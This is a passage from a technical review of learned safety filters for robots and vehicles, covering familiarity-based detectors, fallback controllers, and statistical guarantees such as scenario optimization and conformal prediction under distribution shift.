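| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 84% | 74% | 82% | 57% |

SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy in all six settings, ahead of an ensemble, and took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot, compared with 8.2 for the ensemble. But under shifted conditions, which the uncertainty estimate is meant for, it missed between 27% and 52% of the unsafe runs.

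The estimate still made learning safer. In a three-hour training session on the USB task, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events with SEVI, 32 when the same critic triggered recovery on risk alone, and 56 with no filter. The final success rate was 83% with SEVI, 66% with risk alone, and 71% with no filter. These averages come from three sessions per method. In the simulated nut task, SEVI reduced unsafe events by only 14% compared with risk alone.

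### Familiar does not mean safe

All these methods use familiarity as a substitute for reliability or safety, but familiarity guarantees neither, and an unfamiliar state can still be safe. The vehicle 6 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s is outside the two groups' data, but full braking would stop it 2 m from the wall. A filter based on familiarity would forbid this safe state, reducing performance.

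The opposite error, treating a dangerous state as safe because it resembles the training data, is worse. More than half of the pedestrian data that Yu and colleagues collected came from failed runs, so a density model trained on all of it would rate the approach to a collision as familiar. The methods above avoid this only by using additional information. Kang and colleagues lowered the density of failures by hand, Castañeda and colleagues accept only safe demonstrations, and UNISafe and SEVI learn from failure labels.

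A model can be inaccurate even in a familiar and harmless region. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may incorrectly predict a transition classified as familiar, particularly in complex or random systems. The wet road is an example.

A novelty detector can also miss the novel inputs it is meant to catch. In the car test by Seo and colleagues, a detector based only on how common the predicted internal state was recognised just 56% of the unsafe states, because the world model tends to turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar internal state. Including the present state and the control raised the figure to 87%. Compression can also remove information about a hazard from the internal state, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world models, and a detector that uses only that state then cannot detect the hazard.

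SEVI's uncertainty has a similar weakness. Its loss uses only recorded states, so nothing in training requires ν to be low elsewhere. Shithil and Liu found that uncertainty fell as they added training runs from a region around one type of USB failure. That is good evidence for that region, but it does not show how the network extrapolates to a different kind of failure. Ensembles do not reliably protect against this either, as Cao and Bansal's slippery zone showed.

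### Correcting the controller during use

If a system leaves its training data anyway, it can try to correct its controller while running. GCBF, the method for robot swarms, does this in a step called *policy refinement*. Zhang and colleagues include it because of distribution shift and because a large swarm's states are hard to explore during training. If the learned controller's command violates the certificate condition, the robot measures the size of the violation and adjusts the controller's weights by gradient descent. It stops when the violation reaches zero or after a fixed number of attempts.

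At 6 m and 4 m/s, for example, refinement would change a command to hold speed into one to brake at 1 m/s², the least braking that meets the condition. Qin and colleagues corrected their drones in a similar way during use.

Refinement corrects the controller but leaves the certificate unchanged. Suppose that at 4 m/s, h places the boundary at 3 m instead of 4 m, with γ = 2 per second. At a distance of 4 m, refinement stops as soon as the braking reaches 1.33 m/s², although only full braking can still prevent a collision. Refinement therefore helps when a state is unfamiliar to the controller but the certificate is still correct there, which is doubtful if both were trained on the same samples.

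GCBF+ dropped the refinement step and also switched it off in GCBF, because the step requires communication and has trouble with limited controls. Both drawbacks follow from the certificate condition. The rate of change of h depends on what neighbouring robots do, so a robot needs to know their commands to calculate its own shortfall. And at a distance of 3 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the vehicle would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² to meet the condition, which is more than its limit allows, so refinement cannot find an allowed command.

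### What a fallback controller must be able to do

Detecting an unfamiliar state is useful only if the system has a better option than continuing. That fallback must always produce a command, but the method of Yu and colleagues reports an error when no familiar option is left. Kang and colleagues train a separate policy for this case, which chooses the control with the best LDM value even if that value doesn't meet the threshold.

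The fallback must also work from every state in which it may have to take over. Suppose a detector takes half a second to flag a problem. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s covers 2 m in that time and needs 6 m in total to stop if the fallback brakes fully. If the fallback may use only controls from the data, and the data contain no braking harder than 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 m. Restricting the fallback to familiar controls makes its effect easier to predict, but it has to start earlier.

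Stopping is a good fallback for the vehicle on its empty road, but not for every system. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a robot arm that freezes with a block half out of the tower may leave the tower unstable. For SEVI, Shithil and Liu therefore recorded 150 to 200 recoveries per task, in which a person steered the robot from near failure back to a safer position. The recovery policy stays close to these recordings because its training combines imitation with a reward for low risk.

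That reward comes from the same safety critic that triggers the recovery, and it ignores the critic's uncertainty. When high uncertainty is the trigger, the recovery policy takes over in a state where its reward may have been wrong during training. UNISafe's fallback similarly relies on the same internal state as the rest of the filter. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear. If a distraction makes the camera images unreliable, a fallback that uses other sensors, such as a force or distance sensor, is more likely to work.

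Finally, the fallback has to return control without causing a loop. If it moves the robot just far enough for the nominal controller to pass the test, the nominal controller may immediately repeat its mistake and trigger the fallback again. Shithil and Liu report such switching near the edge of failure early in training. The switching became rarer as the task policy improved, but a nominal controller that no longer learns would keep repeating the mistake.

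## What guarantee survives a change of distribution?

Guarantees for a learned certificate are either formal or statistical. A formal proof covers every state in a region, so it does not depend on how often the system visits each one. A statistical guarantee covers a random draw from a stated distribution, for example "at most 0.1% of runs with starting states drawn from this distribution end in a collision". It needs no solver and works for any number of state variables, but it may no longer hold once the distribution changes.

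### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

Suppose engineers run the vehicle with its finished filter from 3,000 independent random starting states, and it never hits the wall. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when ε is 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to 0.16%, and five would raise it to 0.35%. A bound of 0.001% requires about 300,000 runs without a failure.

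The result applies only to that controller and that distribution of starting conditions. If the engineers change γ in the filter, they have a different controller, and the 3,000 runs are not a test of it. If 2% of the starts in use are at a speed that the test never included, the failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. If the test included every kind of start, but in different proportions from those in use, the change-of-measure bound applies.

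### Bounds that need no test runs

A *generalization bound* infers the violation rate from the training data alone. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, prove one for systems whose controller is already fixed. They draw n starting states at random, record the trajectory from each, and fit a certificate that meets its condition with a margin γ at every moment of every trajectory. With high confidence, the probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the condition at any moment is then at most

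constant × k (ln n)³ / (γ² n),

plus a smaller term, where k is the number of parameters in the certificate. The bound grows with k because a more flexible function can fit the recorded trajectories by chance and still be wrong elsewhere.

For neural networks, this bound is usually too loose to be useful. With 10,000 parameters, and with γ and the constant both set to 1, a bound below 1% requires about 13 billion trajectories. The true constant is unspecified and includes the squares of limits on how sharply the network and the condition can change. The bound has to hold for every function the network could represent, whereas a test only has to evaluate the trained network.

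In their experiments, Boffi and colleagues used tests to bound how often trajectories violate the Lyapunov condition. They trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a random push. Testing on 10,000 further trajectories gave an upper bound of 1.11% on the violation rate, at 99% confidence. When they instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, the bound was 1.99%. With no violations, 10,000 tests would have given a bound of about 0.05%, so most of the 1.11% comes from violations observed in the tests.

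They also use a small violation rate to support a claim about a whole region, for systems whose neighbouring trajectories stay close together. If few starting states violate the condition, every starting state is close to one that satisfies it. Smoothness then implies that a slightly weaker form of the condition holds throughout the region, except near its edge and in a ball around the target. Halving the ball's radius requires 16 times as many trajectories with two state variables and 4,096 times as many with six.

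*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a learned safe set after training. One of its methods combines a simulated run with Lipschitz constants to compute a lower bound on how safe a state is. This method can run during use, around the system's current state, so it does not depend on a distribution of states. However, it is conservative by design.

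Qin and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for trajectories from the training distribution, but theirs covers each robot's certificate and controller together. Their margin γ is 0.01, so the factor 1/γ² alone is 10,000. The bound also assumes that training removed every violation at the samples, which they consider unlikely for very complex systems.

### Scenario optimization

*Scenario optimization* deals with requirements that should hold in infinitely many cases. It enforces the requirement in N randomly drawn cases, optionally discards k of them, and bounds the probability that a new case violates it. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, apply it to three simulated cars that have to steer around each other, a system with nine state variables. Their network's output V should be positive wherever the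 cars can still avoid a collision. They test it as follows:

1. Choose a level δ, and let S be the set of states with V of at least δ.
2. Draw N independent states from S.
3. Simulate the learned safety policy from each state, and count the number k of runs that end in a collision.
4. Choose a small β, and find the smallest ε for which

```
sum over i = 0 … k of  (N choose i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i)  ≤  β
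```

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe. When k is 0, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as it was for the 3,000 runs without a failure.

In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 runs (about 0.02%) ended in a collision. With 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of S is unsafe. Because there are so many samples, requiring near-certainty (β = 10⁻¹⁶) raises the bound only to about 0.026%. An earlier version of the method accepted only sets in which no sample failed. Accepting some failures made the set about 45% larger but lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974%.

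These figures are averages over S, but a filter switches to the safety policy only near the edge of S. If all 731 failures came from the outermost 1% of S by volume, the failure rate there would be about 2%, a hundred times the average.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which UNISafe uses to set its threshold, turns past prediction errors into a margin. Suppose the vehicle's learned function is h = d − 3v²/16, as in the cautious-driver example, while the exact one is d − v²/4. Calibration takes four steps:

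1. Start the vehicle from 99 independent random states, brake fully, and record how close it comes to the wall.
2. Give each run a score, the amount by which h exceeded that closest distance. Here the score is v²/16.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate α, say 10%. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (99 + 1) × (1 − α) = 90. Call it q.
4. Use h − q in place of h.

A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so its score is at most q with probability at least 90%. This probability is called the *coverage*. If the starting speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 4 m/s, q is about 0.81 m. If the speeds in use are instead spread evenly from 0 to 6 m/s, the same q covers only about 60% of runs.

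*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) points out that the 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a particular set could easily give 86%.

Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction can be reduced to scenario optimization. The two methods give the same bound when applied to Lin and Bansal's simulated runs.

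### How these guarantees break

All these methods count independent samples, and successive states of one run are not independent. Thirty runs of 100 states give 3,000 states but only 30 independent samples. If none of the 30 runs fails, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. Treating all 3,000 states as independent would wrongly lower it to 0.1%. One solution is to give each run a single score, such as its largest error. For calibration, Tabbara and colleagues instead draw one state at random from each run.

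A bound that holds for single steps also may not hold for a whole run. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate one-step prediction errors for adaptive cruise control and warn that their result does not cover several steps at once. With 90% coverage per step, the error would exceed the margin an average of 50 times in a 500-step run.

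Tuning on the test data breaks the guarantee too. Suppose engineers test 20 filters on 3,000 runs each, and every filter has a true failure rate of 0.1%. The chance that at least one filter shows no failures is 64%, so picking that one and quoting the usual bound overstates the confidence. The engineers can account for the 20 attempts by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the bound to 0.2%. This correction works only if they fix the list of candidates in advance. If they retrain a certificate on the failures that a test revealed, they need new starts to test it, because a second test on the same 3,000 would show little more than that training removed those failures.

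Retraining can be worth the extra runs. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal's first network gave no usable set with 99.99% safety, but it gave one after they retrained it on simulated outcomes.

### When the filter invalidates its own calibration

A calibrated margin usually goes into a filter, which then changes how the system moves. The calibration runs were collected without that margin, so they may not represent how the system behaves once it is added. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system in which adding the margin turns safe behaviour into certain failure.

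The system has one state x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model assumes dx/dt = u, but in truth dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. The largest model error in a run is between 0.85 and 1.39, and 90% of runs stay below 1.34. A filter that allows for an error of 1.34, with γ = 0.5, requires

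u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

In the model, a larger u raises x, but in reality it lowers x, which falls from 0.5 to 0 in about a third of a second. Every run now becomes unsafe, and the largest model error is always above 2.5.

The example is extreme because the model has the direction of the control's effect wrong. But a smaller error can have the same result if it does not show up in the calibration runs, as with the weak brakes, which are noticeable only under hard braking.

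Other agents can also react to the filter. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous* shift. If a robot keeps a larger distance after calibration, the people around it may move differently, so the prediction errors measured during calibration no longer apply.

The simplest remedy is to test the finished system again. Tabbara and colleagues first calibrate the value at which their filter switches from the nominal controller to a learned safety policy. They acknowledge that this calibration may fail once the filter is running, so they then freeze the filter, run it from new independent starting states, and base the final guarantee on the smallest safety margin in each run. This guarantee does not depend on the first calibration being right. If the result is poor and engineers adjust the switching value, they need another set of runs.

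### Assuming a limit on the shift

*Robust* conformal methods allow for a shift of limited size. Zhou and colleagues prove a version in which coverage is at least 1 − α − ε if the total variation distance between the distributions of errors in calibration and in use is at most ε. With α = 10% and ε = 20%, coverage is at least 70%. They assume such an ε exists but do not estimate it.

Their theorem also does not cover their main filters, which start with a margin of q. The theorem requires a margin of 1.8q because their safety function can change up to 1.8 times as fast as the state.

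Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound only the shift that the filter itself causes. Their method updates the margin r in rounds:

1. Run the current filter from random starting states, and find a value q that the largest model error stays below in most runs.
2. Choose a new margin r′ that is at least q + κ|r′ − r|. The second term limits how much the change of margin can increase the largest error in a run.
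3. Install the filter with r′, and return to step 1.

For example, if r is 0.5, q is 0.8 and κ is 0.2, the new margin is 0.875. The 0.075 added to q covers the change in margin from 0.5 to 0.875. If q is 0.7 in the next round, the margin falls to 0.73. If the filter can always meet its condition with the new margin, then with high confidence at least a fraction 1 − α of runs stay safe from start to finish.

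The method depends on a valid κ, which is hard to obtain. κ can be derived from limits on how sharply the true system, the model and the filter can change, but the true system is unknown. The theoretical value also grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below 1/3. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then holds with less confidence. Even then, it covers only the distribution of starting states and the dynamics used in calibration.

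*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the shift by restricting how far a new policy's action probabilities may depart from those of a policy known to be safe. It caps the likelihood ratio between the two policies, much as C does in the change-of-measure bound, but here the ratio is known because the method assumes that both policies' probabilities can be calculated. The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration sets, and a change in the situations may require new calibration.

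*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a shift can reduce the coverage of its warning region only if it changes the distribution of the policy's error states. Starting farther from the obstacles may therefore not reduce coverage. The paper also suggests describing states by position alone, so that changes in speed do not count as a shift. That would be a poor choice for the vehicle, because its stopping distance depends on its speed.

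### Adjusting the margin during use

*Adaptive* conformal methods assume no limit on the shift and instead change the margin in response to errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this to filters that use camera images. In their method, ACoFi, a network predicts a safety value for each action. Each step works as follows:

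1. Compute a second estimate of the last action's safety from the new image. The score is the amount by which the prediction exceeded this estimate, or zero if it did not.
2. Count a miss if the score is larger than the current margin q.
3. Update the working miss rate: α_new = α_old + λ(α − m), where α is the target rate, λ is a fixed step size, and m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise.
4. Set q so that a share α_new of all past scores lies above it.
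5. Allow the nominal action only if its predicted safety, minus q, is above a threshold. Otherwise use the learned safety policy.

With a target of 20% and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so the filter becomes more cautious after misses and less cautious after accurate predictions. When the working rate falls to about zero, q becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over.

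Whatever the data, the share of misses over T steps is at most the target plus a term proportional to 1/T. If the working rate starts at 20%, the bound is 21.7% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100. Over 20 steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

A low long-run average of misses does not guarantee an accurate prediction at any given moment. Over 1,000 steps, all the permitted misses could occur while the vehicle is approaching the wall. Suppose accurate predictions have raised the working rate to 1, so the margin is close to zero, and the road then becomes wet. The working rate can take up to 25 consecutive misses to return to zero. At ten steps per second, a vehicle moving at 4 m/s covers 10 m in that time.

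A miss is also different from a collision. The network that makes the prediction also helps compute the second estimate, so an error that is the same at successive steps may not count as a miss. A network that rates every state on the way to the wall as equally safe could therefore have few misses before the crash.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each filter. The fixed threshold in the table is the one that best balanced safety and progress in their trials. A violation is a step at which the learned safety value is negative.

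| Filter | Violations per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target 40% | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, target 20% | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

With a target of 10%, ACoFi had one-seventh as many violations as the fixed threshold but reached about 30% fewer goals (20 instead of 29 over all 25 runs). With a target of 40%, it reached more goals than the fixed threshold, so its effect on the number of goals reached is uncertain. The unfiltered car reached more than four times as many goals as the car with any of the filters. Violations are less informative than collisions would be, because they are defined by a learned safety value that may be wrong.

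In a second simulation, a car had to steer around two obstacles. Without disturbance, ACoFi reduced violations from 1.2 steps per run to none. When random changes affected both speed and steering, it reduced them only from 3.4 to 2.4. The largest relative improvement came without a shift, although Huriot and colleagues describe the method as especially helpful in out-of-distribution conditions.

Zhou and colleagues also adjust a margin during use, but their update rule lacks ACoFi's long-run guarantee. They simulated a car following another that brakes or repeatedly stops and starts, with changes in mass, slope, and engine and brake strength. They counted a run as safe if the car always stayed at least 3 m plus 1.5 seconds' travel behind the one in front. No run with any of these filters ended in a collision.

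| Filter | Safe runs out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| CBF filter with one model | 74.4% |
| Fixed calibrated margin, eight models | 88.9% |
| Margin and choice of models adjusted during use | 94.3% |
| CBF filter with all eight models | 99.0% |

The adaptive margin did better than the fixed one in this comparison. In a separate test, a fixed margin selected on development data kept 162 of 180 runs safe and the adaptive margin kept 158 safe, a difference that could be due to chance. The safest filter in the table did not adapt. It required every command to satisfy the barrier condition under all eight models, which included every combination of mass, slope, and engine and brake strength that occurred in the test.
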